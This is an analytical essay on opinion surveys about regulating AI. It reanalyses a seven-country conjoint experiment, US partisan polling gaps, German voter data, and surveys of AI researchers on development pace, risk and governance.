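The largest test is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran it for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveying 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. The survey company Dynata recruited about 2,000 people in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

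Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in up to three features:

- whether the rules would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation;
- whether government authorities or technology firms would write them;
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

Lundgren and Tallberg report marginal means, which are the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over the proposals' other features. A value of 50% means that the feature made no difference. Respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. That 12-point gap is about four times as large as the gap on either of the other two features.

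Marginal means look closer together than the answers to an ordinary forced choice. In three of every seven pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other four, the share who picked safety must have been about

$$0.5 + \frac{0.125/2}{4/7} \approx 0.61$$

or 61%. The same calculation gives between 52% and 53% for government over firms and for international over national rules.

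The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means that respondents preferred the second option.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
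| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Respondents everywhere preferred safety, though in China and India the preference fell just short of statistical significance. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, with a margin of error of only about 1.3 points. Five months later, Fox News found American voters almost evenly split between coordinating AI rules with other countries and acting independently.

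The American preference for government over firms is weaker than other polls suggest. The experiment's result implies that about 52% chose government when the two proposals differed on this point, while 62% of AIPI's respondents chose government-led standards over company-led ones. People in a conjoint experiment weigh several features at once, and many may have looked mainly at safety. Some also weren't reading closely, as 44% of the Americans ticked something else when told to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Careless answers pull every result towards 50%, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed this check.

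Respondents' preferences also depended on what the rules covered. They had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace, but leaned towards government for policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points.

### Left and right in the experiment

After the experiment, respondents answered three questions about economics: whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be under government or private ownership, and whether governments or individuals should ensure that people are provided for. Lundgren and Tallberg averaged each respondent's answers and compared people on the left with people on the right, leaving out those in the centre.

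They preregistered a prediction that the left would prefer government rules more strongly than the right, but found "only limited support" for it. They conclude in the main text that left–right position does not shape preferences over regulatory design, but in the supplement they describe the differences over government and firms as "modest". They show the comparison in charts and publish no formal test of it.

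Other attitudes mattered more. People had a much stronger preference for safety if they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, thought its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. People who wanted their country to cooperate with others, even if it lost some sovereignty, preferred international rules, while those who rejected such cooperation had almost no preference either way. That last result is close to circular, because supporting such cooperation already means accepting much of what an international AI rule would involve.

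Ideology was also only weakly related to whether people wanted regulation at all. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for country and other traits, the left scored 0.09 points above the centre and the right 0.04 below it, a difference of 0.13 with a margin of error of roughly 0.18. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as a low risk. Even at the top of its margin of error, the left–right difference would be about half as large as the difference by perceived risk.

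The adjustments included perceived risk and trust in government and in technology firms. If ideology affects people's views of AI rules through trust or fear, these adjustments would remove its effect. But even before any adjustment, the correlation between ideology and support for regulation was only 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The experiment's main weakness is that its index of ideology covers only economic views. It omits religion, tradition, immigration and national sovereignty, all of which separate left from right in many countries. The index correlated at only −0.07 with willingness to give up sovereignty, so it misses nationalism almost completely. An American who sees nationalism as part of conservatism could argue that the effect attributed to internationalism is an ideological one.

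### Socioeconomic elites are not political elites

In an unplanned analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" and "non-elite" respondents. The 1,632 elite respondents had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. The 6,446 non-elite respondents had none of the three. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not differ clearly on international rules.

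This comparison has little bearing on whether political leaders are more divided than voters. A well-paid dentist or accountant with no role in policymaking counts as elite here, while a union leader without a degree does not, however much influence she has over her party. The comparison also measures the average gap between two social classes, not the gap between Democratic and Republican politicians. Measuring the gap between politicians would require a sample of them split by party, such as those in the surveys of local officials and state legislators.

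Differences between countries may explain part of this apparent class effect. In India, 48% of respondents were in the high-income category, and in China 35%, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indian and Chinese respondents are therefore probably overrepresented in the elite group. Those two countries had the weakest preference for safety, and China had by far the strongest preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg mention no adjustment for country in this comparison.

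### How a party gap can vanish from a regression

In the United States, the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on strict regulation. Eichen and colleagues found no significant party effect once they controlled for ideology and other traits. This doesn't rule out a real difference between the parties, because controlling for ideology means comparing Democrats and Republicans who have the same ideology, which can hide such a difference.

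An invented example shows how. Suppose that 70% of liberals, 60% of moderates and 50% of conservatives want strict regulation, whichever party they belong to. With Gallup's 2025 figures for the share of each ideology in each party, and assuming that 18% of Republicans are moderate and 5% liberal, support among Democrats and then Republicans is

$$0.59 \times 70 + 0.32 \times 60 + 0.08 \times 50 \approx 65$$

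$$0.05 \times 70 + 0.18 \times 60 + 0.77 \times 50 \approx 53$$

per cent. Party has no effect of its own in this example, and a regression with ideology in it would say so. Yet Democrats and Republicans are still 12 points apart, the same gap that the real poll found.

The raw percentages show whether Republican voters favour strict regulation. The regression tests only whether party membership helps predict support once ideology is taken into account. If it doesn't, and ideology explains the gap between the parties, the poll is evidence that ideology matters. Eichen and colleagues don't report how large the effect of ideology was.

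The poll was also too small to rule out a separate party effect. UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025) gives a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of 3.7 points. If about 400 respondents belonged to each party, the margin on the raw gap is about 8 points. Controlling for something that overlaps with party widens it. If $r$ is the correlation between party and ideology, the margin grows by a factor of

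$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

If we guess a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1.4 and the margin rises to about 12 points. A poll of this size could therefore miss a party effect almost as large as the whole gap.

### German voters

In June 2023 the polling company forsa telephoned a random sample of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over for the federal government's press office. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) grouped respondents by the party they intended to vote for. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 94% of left-wing voters supported legal requirements on AI, compared with 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of everyone else, including non-voters.

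The 7-point difference between left and right is probably real. If each side had about 450 voters, the margin of error would be about 4 points before weighting. But people in neither camp differed from the left by more than the right did. Similarly, in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, American independents were much less supportive of government tests than Democrats or Republicans were. People with little attachment to politics may have less faith in laws of any kind.

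The percentages come from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link answers that help to predict one another. A computer searches for the set of arrows that best fits the data without becoming too complicated. The diagram gives the probability of one answer when another is known, including through indirect links. Cremaschi and colleagues blocked some arrows in advance, so that party could influence opinions of AI but not the reverse, and the arrows therefore do not prove cause and effect.

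One arrow runs directly from vote intention to support for legal requirements. Cremaschi and colleagues report that vote intention accounts for 13.4% of the variance in support, while people's views on whether the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough account for 32.9%. They define this share as

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is support and $X$ is the predictor. The top of the fraction measures how much average support varies between groups of voters. Since those averages run only from 84% to 94%, and overall support is 90%, the share can be at most

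$$\frac{(0.944-0.839)^2/4}{0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. The same check gives less than 5% for views of the EU's rules, instead of 32.9%. The published shares therefore seem far too high, although the ranking of the predictors may still be right. It's also unsurprising that an opinion about the strictness of one AI law predicts whether someone wants AI laws.

Cremaschi and colleagues then built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, including those who said "both" in each. Among those who saw a risk, 95% of left-wing voters and 87% of right-wing voters supported legal requirements. Among those who saw an opportunity, the network had no arrow from vote intention to support. Political leaning may start to matter once people think there is a danger and have to decide what the state should do about it. But the search could also have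 left the arrow out because the link was weak and didn't improve the fit enough, and Cremaschi and colleagues don't test whether the two groups differ.

The German result is compatible with the seven-country result. Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all their countries when comparing left and right, which could have hidden a difference found only in Germany. The two studies also measured politics differently. Right-wing German voters include free-market liberals, who would score firmly on the right of an economic index, and nationalists, who might score anywhere on it.

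### Values that pull in different directions

A single left–right scale can hide the effects of the values that make it up. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI. They measured cultural values as well as left–right ideology, including individualism (putting personal freedom ahead of the group's needs) and egalitarianism (favouring equality over hierarchy).

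Individualists had more positive attitudes to AI and egalitarians saw more benefits in it, according to a summary in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of how people discussed ChatGPT. In American politics, individualism is more common on the right and egalitarianism on the left. A typical conservative and a typical liberal would then have different reasons to like AI. On a left–right scale the two effects could cancel out, and ideology would seem irrelevant even though both values mattered.

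That would explain the lack of a left–right difference in enthusiasm for AI, but not necessarily in support for regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that perceived benefits drove people's attitudes to using AI but not to governing it. Someone can expect medical AI to be very beneficial and still want a regulator to check it, as people do with medicines.

Other American research also points to values that don't fit neatly on a left–right scale. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that concern about AI was linked to people's trust in science and to whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. Neither attitude belongs wholly to one party. For example, a conservative parent and a conservative investor may disagree about whether chatbots call for caution.

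The same value can be associated with opposite views of AI in different groups. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey answers to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups with similar values. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them. Secular thinking was associated with a more favourable view of AI in a group of secular, politically moderate people. In a group of people who trusted institutions and joined civic organisations, it seemed to be associated with a less favourable view, though the evidence for this was weaker. An average over all respondents would hide both patterns. The survey asked about AI in general and not about any rule, so these results don't show whether similar opposing patterns affect support for regulation.

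None of these studies compares how economic and social conservatism relate to views on AI rules. An American survey could do so by asking about taxes and business separately from religion and tradition, then testing which answers predict support for measures such as pre-release testing or an international agency.

### No effect, a small one, or several that cancel out

A null result can mean that ideology doesn't matter, that the study was too small to detect its effect, or that opposite effects cancelled out. The seven-country experiment was large enough to detect fairly small differences in the combined sample. Its comparison of elites and non-elites had a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the left and right groups were probably at least as large as the elite group. The experiment should therefore have easily detected a 5-point left–right difference on government versus firms.

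A difference within one country could have been much larger and gone unnoticed. Americans made up a seventh of the sample. If left and right were 10 points apart in the United States and identical everywhere else, the combined difference would be only about

$$\frac{10}{7} \approx 1.4$$

points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that economic ideology has no large effect common to all seven countries, but weak evidence about Americans. American party gaps averaged 9 points in AIPI's forced choices on oversight, which makes an effect of exactly zero in the United States hard to believe.

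Combining countries could also cancel out real effects. In December 2025 Brazil had a left-wing president and the United States had a right-wing one. Pew's figures on American confidence in the government suggest that people may prefer government rules when their own side is in power. If so, the Brazilian left and the American right would both lean towards government rules, and averaging the two countries would make left and right look the same. Separate results for each country would show whether this happened.

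Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were more supportive of government rules, while people who trusted technology companies were less supportive. But the two kinds of trust tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.44. Someone who distrusts both has a reason to want companies regulated and a reason to doubt the officials who would regulate them. Many Republicans in Maryland's 2025 survey seemed to be in this position, since most found it convincing that bureaucrats would write their own bias into AI tests but favoured the tests anyway.

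This kind of distrust does not explain why left and right looked alike in the experiment. People on the economic right trusted the government slightly less and technology firms slightly more, which should have made them less supportive of government rules, but the correlations (−0.07 and 0.06) were too weak to make much difference.

Perceived risk is the most consistent influence in the experiment, and the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' concern about AI has changed over time. Pew Research Center found that by June 2025 Democrats had become about as concerned about AI as Republicans. The two parties may still have been about equally worried six months later, when Lundgren and Tallberg ran their survey. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so the same experiment might now find a larger difference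 between left and right.

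## What AI researchers say

In the seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as a risk were more likely to want rules for it, while their position on the left–right scale hardly mattered. AI researchers understand the technology better than most voters and are much more optimistic about it, so they might want fewer rules. But surveys of researchers mostly cover forecasts, dangers and trust. They rarely include questions about specific measures such as pre-release review, and contain very little about researchers' own politics.

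### Faster or slower

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

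Asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The last group includes those who chose "much slower", whose share of all respondents had grown from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more on safety research, which 72% wanted increased.

Researchers who see a serious danger don't necessarily want to slow down. In the same survey, 51% put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. Since only 34% preferred a slower pace, at least

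$$51 - 34 = 17$$

per cent saw a chance of at least one in ten and still didn't choose to slow down. (This treats the two questions as having the same respondents, which is nearly true.) They may think that faster progress would also make AI safer, or that the benefits justify the risk. Nor did AI Impacts ask about a law to slow development.

Risk ratings from other experts have the same limitation. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a 272-person MIT panel that included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Those ratings may strengthen the case for regulation, but they don't show whether the panel would prefer licensing, a pause or mandatory tests.

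Grace and colleagues had found a similar split over pace among 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that safety research deserved a higher priority. The response rate was 15%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, which would make the profession look more worried than it is.

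A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that researchers who want a slower pace were twice as likely to answer the 2024 survey as everyone else. If $p$ is their true share of the profession, then

$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = 0.34 \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.34}{1.66} \approx 0.20$$

and only a fifth of researchers would actually want to slow down. Under the same assumption, the 72% who want more safety research would shrink to 56%, still a majority. The even split on pace is therefore much less secure than the support for safety research.

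Nobody knows whether the bias is that large, or whether it exists. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits such as career stage or location, which researchers can look up for people who never replied, but they can't look up those people's opinions.

By the time AI Impacts published its fourth survey, the answers were more than 18 months old. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller poll of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems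 and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If so, at least a tenth wanted it stopped.

Based on those figures, researchers may have grown more cautious since 2024, but a sample of 103 people is too small to establish that. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Cybernews also asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI development as a whole.

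### Regulation and trust

Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public the same questions in 2024, so its figures are the best basis for comparing the two. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew listed people in the United States who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It emailed all 7,933 for whom it had addresses, and 1,013 (about 13%) took part.

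Pew defines experts broadly. Its list of conferences includes trade shows such as the AI and Big Data Expo, meetings on fairness and AI governance, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The experts therefore probably include both people who sell AI and people who study its harms. Pew did not weight their answers, because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, and it cautions that the results represent only the people who responded.

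*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and the public were both more likely to worry that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Among experts, 21% were unsure, so at least 40% must have worried about too little regulation. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans shared that worry.

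| Pew's 2024 surveys | Experts | Public | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | no figure | no figure |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% | no figure | no figure |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% | 54% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

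Experts were more than four times as likely as the public to be mainly excited about AI, but they shared the public's worry about lax regulation and much of its distrust of companies. This fits O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' finding that the benefits people see in AI are only weakly related to how they want it governed.

Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, almost the same as the public's 59%. Among those at private companies, only 39% did. The 55% in the table is that high partly because more academics than company experts answered; equal numbers of each would have given about 50%. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate.

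### Open models, training data and international bodies

The largest survey of researchers' views on how to govern AI comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. These respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

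Most of the researchers surveyed agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". The American public seemed to lean the other way in AIPI's polls, but the questions are too different to measure the gap. AIPI gave respondents a definition and an argument on each side, while the London team deliberately left "open source" undefined because researchers dispute its meaning. Some respondents may have been thinking of published code and others of model weights. Academics also have a practical interest in open release, since they can take apart a model they have downloaded but not one kept on a company's servers.

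A question about training data allows a closer comparison. The London team asked whether companies should be able to train models on any text or images that are publicly available, or should need the creator's permission. Explicit permission was the choice of 47% of academics and 43% of researchers in industry, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier survey. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without them, the public's figure is

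$$\frac{37}{75} = 0.49$$

and the researchers' is about 48%, so the apparent difference was almost entirely a difference in how many people had an opinion. The comparison is still rough, because one survey was British and the other covered the world.

Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. The statement didn't mention courts or fines, so agreeing with it doesn't necessarily mean supporting legal liability, which was central to the argument over SB 1047. A person can accept moral responsibility and still oppose a new right to sue.

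O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. They think this hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 4% named regulation, whether too much, too little or badly designed. Portfolio points out that the two surveys don't contradict each other. Someone can think a catastrophe is 10% likely and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

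There is much less evidence on researchers' views of international bodies. Zhang and colleagues, in a survey published in 2021, asked machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to manage AI in the public's interest. According to the summary in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), researchers trusted international institutions and scientific associations more than the American public did, and the military less. That suggests they would be receptive to an international agency, but they could trust an institution in general without supporting giving it inspectors or a veto. None of the newer surveys appears to report a result on an AI treaty or agency.

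### Researchers' own politics

In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Bao emailed a survey to 29,655 researchers at American institutions who had written AI papers, and 2,352 (8%) completed most of it. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and two co-authors later used the survey to test whether scientists' political ideology was linked to the risks and benefits they saw in AI. Bao's team found that 41% of respondents saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

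Bao also asked who should have a say in developing AI regulation. Scientists were more likely to want citizens, users and civic groups involved if they read social science research on AI or rejected the idea that the natural sciences rank above the social sciences. Neither these views nor perceptions of risk show whether a scientist favours strict or loose rules.

No published survey appears to break down AI researchers' support for pre-release review, a pause, open release or an international agency by ideology or party. It is therefore unclear whether left-wing and right-wing researchers disagree about these measures, or whether researchers' politics explain any of their differences from the public.

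Pew found that experts were less likely than the public to lack confidence in the government on AI, perhaps because they knew more about the technology or about the officials working on it. But the share of experts who lacked confidence, 53%, was almost identical to the share of Democrats, whose party then held the presidency. Pew would have found about the same result if nearly all the experts were Democrats and thought like other Democrats.

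Repeating the survey under President Trump would help to separate these explanations. Democrats among the general public had lost much of their confidence by early 2026, and a similar drop among experts would suggest that many of them judge the government as Democrats do. If the experts' answers barely changed, party would be a poor explanation.

Party could make less difference to answers about whether regulation will go far enough. Democrats and Republicans in the public were only 9 points apart, so an entirely Democratic group would be about 5 points above an evenly divided one. Party could matter more among researchers only if it divided them more sharply than it divides the public.

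Evidence about scientists in general can't settle whether AI researchers' politics are linked to their views on AI rules. The Martin Center's *The Scientific Mind* (2025) repeated a 1988 survey of American scientists that included questions on politics, but AI researchers are younger on the whole than people in many scientific professions, more often foreign-born and more likely to work for large companies. There also appears to be no published comparison of AI researchers' political donations with their views on AI rules. Such a comparison would cover only donors, and would leave out foreign researchers in the United States who are not permanent residents, because they can't legally donate to American campaigns.

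Employer and country are the closest available proxies for researchers' ideology, but neither is a good one. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to tell the London team that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they may have been defending their work rather than expressing a political view. The team found no substantial differences between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest on any major issue.

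Whether people think artificial general intelligence is inevitable seems to matter more. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. About half of the London respondents thought such AI was inevitable, and they were much more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), even though wanting speed and fearing catastrophe are usually treated as opposing positions in the political debate.

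### The employees' letter

Surveys of published authors reach too few of the people who build the most advanced models. AI Impacts believes its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses to find people to survey. AIPI's poll on SB 1047 doesn't make up for this, because its group of technology workers is small and loosely defined.

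Employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, but their signatures cannot replace the missing survey, because a letter includes only people who agree with it and come forward. If 1,000 of a hypothetical company's 10,000 employees signed a letter calling for a slowdown, support for a slowdown could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The other 9,000 may have disagreed, missed the letter, disliked one sentence in it or feared for their jobs. More signatures would raise the lower limit without showing how close the true figure was to it.

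Even the lower limit is uncertain, because people sometimes sign a text they only partly accept, or sign because their colleagues have. The signatures also can't be compared with AI Impacts' 34%, because the people in that group could have chosen a faster pace or the current one, and a letter doesn't offer those options.

The letter is still evidence that some people with inside knowledge felt strongly enough to act, possibly risking their careers, and a survey of a few thousand academics could easily miss them. Finding out how many of their colleagues agree would take an anonymous survey of all staff, or a random sample, run by someone other than their employer. The companies already have the staff lists needed for this.

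## Why the gap between the parties changes from poll to poll

Nearly every survey of the American public about AI reports results by party, but those results often conflict, even when pollsters ask about regulating AI in general rather than about specific measures. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on these general questions runs from −5 points to nearly +30.

### Five questions about regulation in general

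Vanderbilt University polled 1,032 adults between 20 and 23 February 2026 and published the results in March. It found that 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured regulation. The university's release doesn't give the question's wording. It calls the subject "technology regulation", according to the Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* (2026). Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* describes it both as regulating AI and as regulating technology companies. Some respondents may have been thinking of social media as much as of AI.

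In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 adults, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that AI should be "strictly regulated by the government" (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

In October 2026 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether they wanted, in the newspaper's paraphrase, the federal government "doing more to regulate the use of AI rather than the companies regulating themselves". In the summer of 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" on AI regulation.

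The widest gap between the parties came in March 2026, when Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults a similar question about whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI".

| Poll | Answer in favour of regulation | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, February 2026 | Favour regulation | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Massachusetts, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
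| Georgia, October 2026 | Government should do more, not leave it to companies | 82% | 61% | +21 |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Government is not doing enough | 88% | 59% | +29 |

Republican support ranges from 54% to 61% across the five polls, while Democratic support ranges from 56% to 88%. Five polls of different populations can't establish a rule, but Democratic support also varied more than Republican support between AIPI's two questions on formal review. Explaining why the gap changes therefore mostly means explaining why Democrats' answers differ so much from poll to poll.

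### Verdicts on the government in office

A Republican was president when Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked people to judge what the government had done. Democrats could answer "too little" because they wanted AI rules, disapproved of Trump, or both. Republicans who wanted more rules had to criticise their own side to give the same answer.

Quinnipiac also asked whether businesses were "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". Among Democrats 84% said no, as did 67% of Republicans, a gap of +17 compared with +29 for the government. Republicans were more likely to have no opinion on either question. Without the undecided, the gaps are

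$$\frac{88}{94}-\frac{59}{82} \approx 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{84}{93}-\frac{67}{83} \approx 0.10$$

or 22 points for the government and 10 for businesses. The difference between them is still 12 points. Companies don't belong to a party, so loyalty to the president has less to do with people's opinion of them. But transparency is also a milder demand than regulation, which could account for some of the difference.

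Annenberg's data suggest that different expectations of AI explain little of its gap. In the spring, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of +24. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country gave that answer, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect. Suppose those 7 points consisted entirely of people who would otherwise have been in the most optimistic group. They would add

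$$7 \times (0.83 - 0.43) \approx 3$$

points to the gap, leaving about 21 of the 24 unexplained.

Worry about AI may matter more than that calculation implies. Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap nearly as large as the one on regulation. The two parties may expect AI to affect the country in similar ways but differ in how much those effects alarm them. In June 2025, though, they had been equally concerned, while in a Pew survey that March Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, as Anderson and Bishop report.

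In Pew's 2024 survey, taken under a Democratic president, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to worry that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. Annenberg and Quinnipiac found gaps more than twice as large after Trump's return. The comparison is only suggestive, because Pew asked about the future and the other two asked about performance so far.

Broader views of the country have moved in the same way. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, found that between 2024 and 2026 Democrats became much more negative about the country's future and Republicans much more positive. The effect can be large when a question names politicians. In Annenberg's spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump at regulating AI. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues listed,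 and 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same. Democrats and Republicans in the same survey were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little, and were equally likely to want the states to take the lead.

### Government, regulation and harm

The Massachusetts question mentioned government without asking respondents to judge it, and support for strict regulation was still 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Distrust of Trump would be expected to lower Democrats' support, because his administration would be doing the regulating.

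In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating the effect of mentioning government. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 adults whether they supported federal funding for AI research and, separately, industry funding for it. Support among Democrats was 10 points higher than among Republicans for federal funding (54% to 45%) and 4 points higher for industry funding (57% to 53%). The parties rated the risk of AI to society almost identically, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans choosing one of the top two ratings. Democrats were thus relatively more favourable to government involvement, even with Trump in charge of the money. Funding research is different from regulating AI, but the parties' views on both reflect their long disagreement over how much the government should do.

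Local officials showed the same preference under a Democratic president. When Hatz and colleagues asked them in 2022 and 2023 whether "AI should be regulated by the government", party was one of the two largest influences the researchers found on their answers. By contrast, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether "AI requires regulation", without naming a regulator, and found that trust in government made no difference to the answers.

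People may infer Trump's position from the word "regulation" alone. In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), 48% of adult citizens thought he wanted less government regulation and 24% thought he wanted more. If Republicans had followed him, their support should have dropped whenever a pollster used the word. Republican answers fell within a narrow range across the five polls, which gives little sign of such a drop.

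Democrats also don't always favor regulation more than Republicans do when a question mentions government. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation or having strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, a gap of −6 points. With about 350 people in each party, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points, so the parties may not have differed, but the poll would probably have shown a 20-point Democratic lead if there had been one.

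The gap also depends on how much regulation people have to endorse. In one Verasight poll, 92% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans wanted either "some" or "significant" regulation of AI, a gap of +2. Only 65% and 51% wanted "significant" regulation, a gap of +14. The word "strictly" in the Massachusetts question set a high threshold. When a question doesn't specify how much regulation, a Republican who wants a few rules and a Democrat who wants many can give the same answer.

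Two sets of results from Georgia, collected by the same university for the same newspaper, differ in several of these ways at once. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia wrestles with how to govern AI without stifling innovation* (2026) reports that 78% of likely Democratic primary voters and 67% of likely Republican ones supported federal rules for AI in April. Each sample had 1,000 voters, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Interactive* (2026) and its Republican counterpart, so the gap of +11 has a margin of error of only about 4 points. By October the gap was +21. The October question added the word "more", which implies a criticism of current policy, and contrasted government regulation with self-regulation. It was also asked about two weeks after Trump publicly celebrated an accord under which AI companies would "self-police", so Democrats may have been rejecting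 his policy and some Republicans defending it. Primary voters also tend to be more partisan than general-election voters, which makes the smaller gap in April more striking.

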